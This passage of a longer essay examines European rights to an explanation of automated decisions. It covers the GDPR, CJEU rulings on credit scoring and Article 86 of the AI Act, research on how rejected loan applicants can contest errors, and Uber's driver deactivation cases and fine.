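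They also argued from timing. Organisations must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain the data or soon afterwards, when there is usually no decision to explain yet. Article 15 repeats the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future. They concluded that Article 15 also covers only the system in general.

Selbst and Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). People can make an Article 15 request at any time, including after a refusal, so the argument about timing doesn't apply to those requests. Selbst and Powles also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated so neatly, because someone who knows how a scoring model works and which facts about her it used can often work out why she got her score. Finally, they argued that the information must be meaningful to the person asking, who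 is the one affected, so it must at least enable her to use her rights, including the right to contest the decision.

Wachter and her colleagues seem to be right about Article 22(3), which doesn't mention explanation. But to establish a right to explanation, Selbst and Powles needed only to show that a person cannot sensibly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and that she can get those reasons under Article 15.

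### How credit scores came within the rules

CK faced another obstacle. Article 15(1)(h) applies to automated decisions, and a credit agency can say that it only supplies a score and that the bank or phone company decides whether to refuse the customer.

The CJEU paused CK's case while it dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but would not reveal which facts it used or how it weighted them. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

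The Court's main reason was that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either the lender or the agency. The lender makes the decision without knowing the logic behind the score, and the agency could refuse to explain that logic by saying that it makes no decision. Under SCHUFA, the agency has to answer because it knows the logic.

The drawback is that the test is rather vague. If a phone company automatically refuses everyone below a certain score, it plainly draws strongly on the score. If an employee also looks at a customer's payslips and sometimes overrides the score, it is much less clear whether the company does so. The customer can't see from outside which of these happened.

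### What the agency has to explain

In CK's case, the CJEU found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The main purpose is to let them express a view on the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument. The Court also cited recital 71, but it based the right on the binding text of Article 15.

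The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The description must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every computing step is enough.

A formula with 40 terms might be complete and accurate, but most phone customers could do nothing with it. If the agency listed several hundred steps, the customer would probably never find the one that mattered, such as a lookup of an old address. The agency has to explain the calculation even if the system's complexity makes that hard.

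The Court suggested that a national court might be satisfied if the agency explained how far different personal data would have changed the result. A statement such as "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years" is short and clear, but it might not help anyone prove a mistake.

The CJEU's answer on CK's two contradictory ratings is less satisfying. If the agency had withheld the rating it actually sent to the phone company, she could get it under the general right of access to personal data. The agency would also have to explain how it reached that rating and why it differed from the one it had told her about. But the Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true. The CJEU said that the right of access lets people check their personal data, but it did not say how they could check an explanation of the calculation.

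The expert had wanted CK to have the formula for this purpose. A formula can be a good way to test an explanation, even though the Court was right that it is a poor explanation itself. Without the formula, someone who receives a short, clear and false explanation depends on the data protection authority to check it. The authority can demand whatever information it needs from the agency.

### Trade secrets

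Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access where it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that this rule conflicts with the GDPR, because somebody has to weigh access against secrecy in each case. An agency cannot use secrecy to justify telling a person nothing. If it claims secrecy, it must now give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

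This compromise is mostly sensible. A rival can't get a copy of a scoring model by applying for a phone contract, and an agency can't settle the matter just by claiming a trade secret. But Recent ECL's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary by consumer lawyers, notes that consumers still can't demand the contested information directly. CK might have to rely on an official to spot an error in material about her that she isn't allowed to read. By contrast, the patient in the case of the dogs' prescriptions could spot the error herself because she knew she had dogs.

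### What happened next in Austria

The national court still had to decide CK's dispute in line with the CJEU's ruling, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Other Austrian authorities started applying the ruling almost at once.

Twelve days after the judgment, Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the country's data protection authority, wrote to the credit agencies' trade body. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that answers must deal with the individual's case. It also reminded agencies that they could face fines.

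In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided a similar complaint from 2018 against what seems to have been the same agency. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), the agency had denied making automated decisions and said it had no specific scores for the complainant, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018. The court rejected the agency's trade secret defence because the agency had neither identified the secrets nor given them to the court to weigh, and ordered it to provide an explanation within four weeks. Along with CK's contradictory ratings, this suggests that false answers are a real danger and that people may need someone with legal powers to expose them.

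datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that later in 2025 the authority prohibited another agency, KSV1870, from calculating a complainant's scores and passing them on for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consented.

Austria's highest administrative court has ruled more favourably for the agencies. In June 2026, Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if a customer's score was poor, and the lower court had thought this possibility was enough to give him a right to an explanation. The agency's lawyers objected that the law could not cover a score that might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to a decision. The higher court agreed that the right requires a concrete automated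 decision about him, and annulled the judgment because the lower court had not established that there was one.

This reading of the GDPR is defensible, because someone who hasn't been refused has nothing to contest. But to get the explanation from the agency, people may first need to find out from the shop whether it refused them automatically, and the shop has little reason to tell them.

The same court also ruled that month that the general statistics an agency uses to calculate its scores are not in themselves personal data, as PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports. The court overturned a judgment that had ordered an agency to hand over such statistics.

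### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex III also lists systems for critical infrastructure, but the right doesn't cover them.

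The person makes the request to the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with significant effects, including scores that others draw strongly on | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, even if a person decides |
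| Who must explain | Whoever controls the data processing, such as a credit agency | The organisation that uses the AI system and takes the decision |
| What they must explain | How the process used the person's data to reach the result | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Link to a right to contest | Yes, through Article 22(3) | None |

Article 86 helps loan applicants most when a bank officer reads an AI-generated score and then makes his own decision. His involvement may mean that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply, but Article 86 still can. However, it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

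The Act's right to an explanation would probably have done little for CK. The phone company made the decision, but it may only have bought a score from a system that the agency ran. If so, it is doubtful that the company used the system under its own authority. A fixed formula that gives several facts equal weight also may not be an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. Robodebt's income averaging would almost certainly fall outside that definition.

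### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date set by Article 113 of the original Act, because it isn't among the exceptions to that date. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but changed neither Article 86 nor the general date. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, likewise says that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates.

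But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL (2026).

Annex III only lists uses. Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk and exempts some of them, is in the postponed part of the Act. This is a difficulty for a refused borrower, who could reply that Annex III is already in force, that anyone can read the list, and that lawmakers went through the Act's timetable in detail and chose to leave Article 86 alone.

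Article 111(2) makes her position worse. Under the amended article, operators of high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed rules start in December 2027 are bound by the Act only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include deployers, so companies using today's credit-scoring systems are exempt unless those systems change in this way. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

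Article 86 is therefore best read as in force but not enforceable by the borrower until December 2027. Even then, a bank that keeps its old scoring system unchanged may not owe her an explanation under Article 86. A court could interpret the article more generously, but for now a person refused credit should rely on the GDPR.

### A statement or an exchange

Article 15(1)(h) requires only a statement. CK can make another request after a reasonable interval, but the article doesn't oblige the agency to respond to her objections to its answer. If she writes back that she didn't understand, she can argue that the agency hasn't yet explained itself intelligibly, but that would only get her a clearer version of the same statement.

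Article 22(3) comes closer to an exchange, because it gives people a right to involve a human, express their view and contest the decision, but it doesn't expressly entitle them to a reasoned reply. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment". In the Parliament's draft, a human made this assessment, so the explanation would have come after somebody had looked at the case and would have been close to a reply. The negotiators kept the phrase only in the recital, where it is ambiguous and not binding.

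Article 86 requires explanations but gives people no right to respond to them. European law now clearly requires one half of answerability, which is giving reasons. The other half, a duty to respond to objections, is at best implied.

An invented letter to CK shows how much this matters. Suppose that the agency starts everyone at 500 points. It deducts 40 for her age, 60 for her district and 30 because she moved recently, and adds 50 because she has no unpaid debts. Her score is 420, and the phone company refuses anyone below 450. The agency could write:

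> On 3 March we calculated a credit score for you and sent it to your phone company. Your score was 420, and the company automatically refuses customers who score below 450. We used your date of birth, your address, the date you moved there and our record of unpaid debts, which shows none. People of your age, people in your district and people who have moved recently leave bills unpaid more often than average, so these facts lowered your score. Having no unpaid debts raised it. With everything else the same, you would have scored at least 450 if you had been over 30, if you had lived at your address for two years, or if people in your district had an average payment record. We told you earlier that your credit standing was very good. That result came from another calculation, which gave each fact equal weight, and we did not send it to the phone company. We enclose a copy of your data, which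 you can ask us to correct. You can also tell us your view of the score, contest it, and ask a member of our staff to reconsider it.

This would probably satisfy the CJEU, though a stricter national court might also want the points for each fact. It is a good letter, far better than anything CK is known to have received from the agency before the ruling. She could still reasonably ask:

- **Why do my neighbours' unpaid bills count against me when I have paid all of mine?** This asks for a justification, and Article 15(1)(h) requires only an explanation.
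- **How much more often do people in my district fail to pay?** The letter says only "more often than average". After the Austrian ruling on statistics, she may not be able to demand the figure as personal data.
- **Why does a contract for 10 euros a month require 450 points?** The phone company chose the cut-off, so the agency may not know.
- **I moved because my landlord sold the building. Does that make a difference?** She can tell a member of staff, but the letter doesn't say whether staff may depart from the formula.
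- **How do I know that you really used this calculation?** She can complain to the data protection authority, which can inspect the agency's records.
- **If you raise my score, will I get the contract?** The agency can reconsider the score, but it cannot make the phone company accept her.

A well-informed employee could answer several of these in a few minutes, and what CK learned would affect what she did next. If staff may not depart from the formula, for example, telling them about her landlord would achieve little, and she would do better to dispute the use of her district or try another phone company. She could instead go to the authority and the courts, but that route is slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after she won her first judgment.

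## Which explanations help a rejected loan applicant prove a mistake

In the invented letter, the credit agency told CK that she would have passed if she had been over 30 or had lived at her address for two years. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and many recommend it for laypeople because it is short and easy to understand. But CK could learn what would have got her the phone contract without knowing whether the agency had scored her wrongly.

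In May 2026, Freiesleben and colleagues asked what evidence should, by a bank's own standards, make it reverse a loan refusal. They concluded that the popular methods of explaining a model's output do not provide this evidence.

### What counts as a mistake

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can only estimate the probability from its records, and it lends if the estimate is above a threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues use these symbols:

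- y is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not.
- x stands for the true facts about her, and x̃ for the facts in the bank's records.
- p(x) is the true probability that someone with the facts x repays, and p̂(x̃) is the model's estimate from the records.
- τ is the threshold.

The bank's actual decision, d̂(x̃), is 1 (lend) if p̂(x̃) > τ and 0 (refuse) otherwise. The decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ y, meaning the bank refused someone who would have repaid or lent to someone who would not. With the true facts and the true probability, the bank's decision would have been d(x), which is 1 if p(x) > τ and 0 otherwise. The actual decision is epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x).

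A bank can judge an applicant's facts correctly and still refuse someone who would have repaid. Suppose 100 applicants share the same facts, 85 of them would repay, and the bank requires a repayment probability above 0.90. If it refuses all 100, it has judged the facts correctly but turned away 85 people who would have repaid, a risk it accepted when it set the threshold. None of the 85 can prove the mistake directly, because they never get the chance to repay the loan.

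"Normative" here refers to the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay, not to fairness. If people in CK's district leave more bills unpaid, refusing her partly because of her district may be correct in this sense, even if she finds it unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also object on moral grounds, but they set those objections aside. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation, where a bank should find it hard to resist an argument based on its own principles.

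They add two weaker levels, which concern errors about people whose facts are close to the applicant's.

| Level | What has gone wrong | Is this enough to reverse her refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | She would have repaid | Yes |
| Epistemically contestable | Her true facts put her above the threshold | Yes |
| Somewhere contestable | The model leads to a wrong decision about her or about someone similar | No |
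| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for her or for someone similar, perhaps without affecting any decision | No |

Almost every model is inaccurate somewhere, so an applicant who proves only this has proved very little about her own refusal.

### Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors

A counterfactual explanation describes a person who would have received the opposite decision but is otherwise as similar as possible to the applicant. To find one, a program makes small changes to the applicant's details, runs the model on each version, and keeps the smallest change that flips the result. Freiesleben and colleagues did this with a well-known set of 1,000 German loan records. Their model refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This looks absurd, and if the two requests deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must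 be wrong. But the applicant can't tell whether the bank should approve the loan of 1,344 marks or refuse both.

The paper gives an artificial example in which the right decisions are known. Each applicant has a single characteristic x, a number between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank wants to lend to people above 0.5. Its badly wrong model estimates that chance as 2x for anyone below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so the bank approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. If her x were 0.26, the estimate would be 0.52 and she would get the loan. People this similar deserve the same decision, so she has found a real error, but it is the loan at 0.26. Her own refusal is correct because her chance of repaying is below 0.5.

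LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates how the model treats files similar to the applicant's. It generates many slightly altered copies of her file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weight on each fact indicates whether increasing its value raises or lowers the estimate. For the German applicant, the requested amount had a positive weight of 0.0614, so asking for more money improved the estimate, although most people would expect the opposite.

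The line is only an approximation calculated afterwards, and Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, note that this family of methods has attracted criticism for that reason. If the line fits badly, the odd weight may come from the line rather than the model. Even if the line fits perfectly, the odd weight would not show that the bank was wrong to refuse the applicant. Suppose that asking for 3,000 euros instead of 2,000 lowers her true chance of repaying from 0.80 to 0.78, while the model's estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.72. The model has the direction wrong, but if the bank requires a chance of 0.90, it should refuse her either way.

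An anchor is a set of conditions under which small changes to an applicant's other facts almost never alter the decision. In the German data, one anchor combined a certain checking-account status with a loan of more than 31 months, and a simpler model refused all 83 people in the training data who met both conditions. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this with a rule that people with certain savings should get loans of that length. Ten of the 83 also fitted the rule, so if the rule is right, the model is wrong about people like them. The researchers conclude that such a conflict, too, shows only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

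That conclusion seems too strong for applicants who meet the rule themselves. If the rule has no exceptions, refusing such an applicant is a mistake, and she can show this without an anchor. The paper supports its conclusion with a counterexample in which the applicant doesn't meet the rule. In practice this may not matter much, because rules like "a very high salary is enough" do have exceptions, such as heavy debts, and the bank will reply that she is an exception.

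The applicant who should have asked for 38 marks more was also judged by an unusually bad model, which the researchers had deliberately allowed to become too complex. It classified 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. A bank that saw this counterfactual should worry about its model. The finding would therefore be more useful to an auditor, who can question the whole system, than to the applicant. But all three methods at least measure how the model behaves, whereas a language model's explanation of its own decision may not reflect what it actually did.

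### One applicant and three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal: wrong recorded facts, equally good models that disagree, and facts the model did not use that would change the result. The woman in the earlier example earns 900 euros a month and has a steady job and two recorded defaults. In this version, which uses invented figures closer to real lending, the bank requires an estimated chance of repayment above 0.90. The model estimates hers at 0.82, so the bank refuses.

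She asks to see her file and finds that one of the defaults belongs to another woman with the same name. To learn whether this matters, she needs what the researchers call what-if access, which lets her run the model on a limited number of alternative facts. The model returns 0.88 with one default and 0.93 with none. If neither default had been hers, the bank would have had to reverse the refusal or argue that its own model was unreliable. But one of them is hers, and 0.88 is still too low, so she has proved that her file contained an error but not that the refusal was a mistake.

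Next she asks how other models would have judged her corrected file. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 20 models in the same way on the same data, including the one it uses, and 8 approve her while 12 refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the chance that a model from this process misjudges her is at least the smaller of the two shares, here 8 in 20, or 40%. This is because 8 models are wrong if the correct decision is to refuse her, and 12 are wrong if it is to approve her.

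A randomly chosen model would be wrong about her at least 40% of the time, but that isn't the chance that this particular refusal was a mistake. If she really is too risky, all 12 models that refused her are right, including the bank's. She has shown that her refusal depended partly on luck, and that the bank has no good reason to prefer its model's answer to the opposite one. That is an excellent reason for somebody to review her case properly, but it doesn't show that the bank should lend her the money.

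Agreement among the models would not have proved much either if they had all used the false record. The theorem assumes that the facts are correct, so she was right to check the file first. The researchers also recommend that the bank draw the models at random, without regard to her facts, because otherwise it could pick 20 that happen to agree.

The remaining default dates from two months she spent in hospital, and she repaid the debt soon afterwards. The model has no input for this information. Suppose the bank has records of 500 earlier borrowers with a single default of this kind, and 470 of them (94%) repaid their next loan. If 94% is the best estimate of her chance of repaying, she is above the threshold and the bank should lend. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence and defend their use with the principle of total evidence, which holds that beliefs should be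 based on everything one knows. They also prove that an ideal model with additional facts makes, on average, no more mistakes than one without them. This makes sense because the model with more facts could always give the extra facts no weight.

A real bank will rarely have 500 matching borrowers. Without them, the applicant would have to persuade an employee that her illness matters enough, a process the researchers expect to be something like a negotiation. Their theorem also assumes that the bank has the extra fact about everybody, whereas real applicants volunteer the facts that help them and leave out the rest. An employee who hears only favorable facts should discount them a little and ask for the hospital letter. Still, a conversation is best suited to correcting this kind of mistake, because nobody at the bank could have found the illness in the file.

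### What counterfactuals can still do

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, August 2026) gives a somewhat more positive assessment of counterfactuals. It distinguishes evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision, and requires an explanation to provide only the first. The German applicant's explanation meets that standard, because learning that she would have got a loan by asking for more money gives her good grounds to demand a check. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from the different standards they apply.

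They disagree more deeply about discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly leave out. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, that counterfactual may be all he needs to show what was wrong with the decision in his case. He doesn't have to prove that he was the best candidate, because his objection is that the decision depended on his race.

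The applicant has to be given the right counterfactual, however, and a single refusal has many. Another year of experience might also have got him the interview, and an employer would much rather tell him that. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this selective choice. They argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals an improper reason, even if a smaller change would also have flipped the decision. Checking them all takes many tests because characteristics can matter in combination. For example, a model might reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of another race. There are seven combinations to check with three yes-or-no characteristics, and 1,023 with ten.

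Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are a poor tool for exposing wrong records. They imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. If the bank happens to tell her that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, she can work out that hers is already lower. If it tells her that she would have qualified with a larger deposit, she learns nothing about the error. The bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is right.

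Another of their examples concerns Yaojun, whom a hospital's model places at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which the body tends to hold too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him see which of his circumstances to bring up. The example is awkward, though, because thalassemia itself often causes anaemia and fatigue. The prediction could still be correct even if he is right that the model's reasoning fails in his case. Likewise, a loan applicant may discredit one reason for her refusal even though the refusal was correct.

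Huang and Grote propose that affected people should be able to choose and run several counterfactuals themselves, which is almost the same as what-if access. Kyle Behm, for instance, could have tested whether a better result on the personality test would have got him the job. The number of queries would need a limit, because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Most people also wouldn't know what to ask, just as a patient with headaches may not know which habits matter until a doctor asks about them. Huang and Grote therefore recommend case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes. That would cost much more than an automatic sentence in a letter, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

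Huang and Grote also describe the relationship between the bank and the applicant more realistically. They treat the two as opponents, because an organisation that helps people find its errors risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank and a creditworthy applicant want the same thing, though they admit that many real disputes aren't like this. Given the contradictory ratings CK received, Huang and Grote's assumption seems safer.

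### Whether the GDPR already gives access to this evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues say that people in the European Union arguably already have a right to all of this evidence. Their argument is convincing for recorded facts, which people can see and get corrected, and for the illness, which the applicant can raise under Article 22(3) if the decision was solely automated.

Legal support for what-if access is harder to find. If an agency gives the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested in CK's case but chooses which differences in the data to describe, the applicant again faces the problem of selective explanation. A bank would also object that repeated queries could expose its trade secrets.

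The argument is weakest for predictive multiplicity. The researchers rely on recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of errors. But recitals aren't binding, and Article 15(1)(h) covers only the procedure the bank applied, which did not use the other 19 models. Most banks would have to build those models to meet such a request. The researchers reply that if an organisation cannot support people in contesting its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them. That is a reasonable argument for a new rule, but an applicant who demanded the 19 models under the current rule would probably lose.

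### Dialogues with fixed rules

The GDPR also doesn't specify how a challenge should proceed, as Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*. They propose a formal dialogue in which the affected person and a representative of the organisation take turns presenting arguments. Some of the same researchers had noted earlier, in *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020), that AI research had paid much less attention to the right to contest a decision than to the right to an explanation.

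People can discuss a decision without challenging it. *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* gives the example of a program that classifies a beer as Blanche. The user can ask why, ask what "bitterness" means, or ask why it isn't a stout. If an explanation doesn't satisfy him, he can get a different one. He then decides whether to trust the classification, but the classification never changes. A bank could offer refused applicants a dialogue like this without reconsidering any loans.

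In the system that Dignum and colleagues propose, the affected person can win. Arguments come in three forms:

- A supposition simply asserts something, such as that the bank should refuse the loan. The other side can answer it by supposing the opposite, which amounts to asking "why?"
- An association derives a conclusion from premises, for example that someone can't have a youth loan because he is over 18. The other side can attack a premise or present a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion.
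- A perception rests on the data that the AI system received, such as an age on an identity card. The other side can dispute it if the data is wrong or the system misread it.

Suppositions are the weakest arguments and perceptions the strongest, and the ranking of other arguments depends on the setting. After each turn, the arguments either support the decision or they don't, and the next party has to reverse that result. The first party with no strong enough argument left loses, so the decision stands if that is the affected person, and the appeal succeeds if it is the organisation.

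The paper's examples combine into a short dispute. The bank refuses a youth loan because the applicant is over 18. He replies that he is under 25 and unemployed, which answers the bank's objection if the loan conditions make an exception for such people. The bank then points to his identity card, which shows that he is 26. He loses the dispute unless he can show that the card is wrong or that the bank misread it.

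A program can settle this dispute only because someone has written down the age limit, the exception and the fact that the exception takes priority. Dignum and colleagues say that automatic arbitration needs a strict list of acceptable arguments and evidence. Their illustrative list includes factual errors, unfairness, choosing the wrong norm or misapplying one, and treating people with the same characteristics differently. They add that people should be able to challenge the list itself.

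Algocate, an earlier interactive tool by Henin and Le Métayer, has the same requirement. It uses norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues find the idea sound but the tool hard to use in practice, because someone has to state all the norms in logical form and rank the arguments by strength. The organisation must also have kept adequate records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which draws on Henin and Le Métayer's work, observes that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded.

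The woman with the two defaults could probably get the false one removed in such a dialogue, since a factual error is the easiest objection to list in advance. She would have more trouble arguing that her illness excuses the other. She would win if the bank's rules said that a default during a hospital stay doesn't count, but a bank that had thought of this could have put it in the model. If the rules don't mention illness, the program can't determine whether it outweighs a default. One advantage of fixed rules is that she can't lose merely because she argues badly, if she can find the right argument on the list. She still needs someone at the bank with the authority to consider facts that the list leaves out.

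## Uber's driver deactivations and the right to human review

Uber says that people review its decisions to block drivers from its ride-hailing app. Drivers have disputed this before courts and regulators since 2020. Their cases have produced some of the clearest European rulings on the difference between reviewing an automated decision and merely approving it.

### The complaint and the fine

A driver whose account Uber deactivates can't earn money through the app until Uber restores it. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

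On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board summarises the findings in its notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers if it detected signs of fraud or if their customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Uber also failed to tell drivers enough about these decisions. The authority accepts that Uber has since stopped the violations.

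Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the signs of fraud included apparent detours to raise the fare and trips that a driver seemed to have accepted without intending to complete them. The only larger GDPR fine is the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber's fine is still less than half of the legal maximum.

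Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago" and that drivers can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. Uber also disputes the authority's finding that software sometimes removed drivers permanently. It says it never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber could be right about permanent removals and still have broken the law with temporary suspensions, during which drivers also lose income.

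Uber calls the fine disproportionate partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes drivers suspended over suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. Such a small number also makes the lack of review harder to excuse, because one employee could have spent an hour on each driver and finished in about 16 working days.

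The drivers get none of the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation, Sterling reports.

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying on automated processing alone to assess somebody's behaviour.

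Europe's data protection authorities treat Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, although the word "right" in it suggests that a driver has to object first. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) quotes their guidelines on this point. An adviser to the CJEU took the same view in SCHUFA, the credit-scoring case. This reading helps drivers who don't know that software suspended them, because they could hardly object to it.

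The ban has three exceptions. Software may make the decision alone if:

- this is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it
- the person has explicitly consented

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

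The contract exception is the most natural one for Uber. But under the guidelines, automation is not necessary if the organisation could achieve the same goal by less intrusive means, and having a person check 126 cases a year is an obvious alternative. The exception is more plausible for suspected fraud, where there are probably many more cases and a delay may let the fraud continue.

The rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply only when software lawfully makes that decision alone. If an employee properly reviews a driver's case but reaches the wrong decision, Article 22 doesn't entitle the driver to contest it. A company can therefore avoid the article by showing that a person was involved, so the article's reach depends heavily on what counts as involvement.

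### The risk team in Kraków

Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, with the support of a British drivers' union, after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that two members of its risk team had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 the court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. In a separate case that year, six drivers won an order to reactivate their accounts. But Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing* reports that Uber did not appear in court. Nobody therefore tested its evidence.

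In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of the March 2021 ruling. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the procedure Uber said it followed. Software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and internal protocols required the two employees to examine other facts and circumstances before confirming it. That would be a real review, but for three of the four drivers, the court found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome. Uber had sent these drivers messages that didn't specify what they had supposedly done, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had otherwise contacted them or let them give their side.

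The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding on the account. The court also mentioned that the team worked in Kraków, Poland, but this shouldn't matter much, because an employee there can phone a driver in London.

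The fourth driver lost. Uber had told the driver what the alleged breach was and held an interview before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that people had really taken part in the decision. The court also rejected the driver's claim to an explanation of the software, holding that Article 15(1)(h) covers only fully automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision.

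That objection seems right. A company could hold a short interview to avoid explaining a score that almost entirely determined its decision, at least until people can enforce Article 86 of the AI Act. The court also relied on the undisputed fact that the interview took place, which is evidence that somebody listened but not that anything the driver said could have changed the outcome.

TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* describes two other cases the court decided the same day. Six Uber drivers and three drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, asked for their data and for information about the companies' software, including how it assigned rides, set prices and estimated the probability of fraud. Metikoš reports that the court granted most of the requests. Across the three cases, it required the companies to reveal which factors counted and roughly how much,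 in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Like the CJEU in CK's case two years later, the court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything.

The drivers won but did not get their information promptly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and faced a penalty of 584,000 euros.

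### What a reviewer needs

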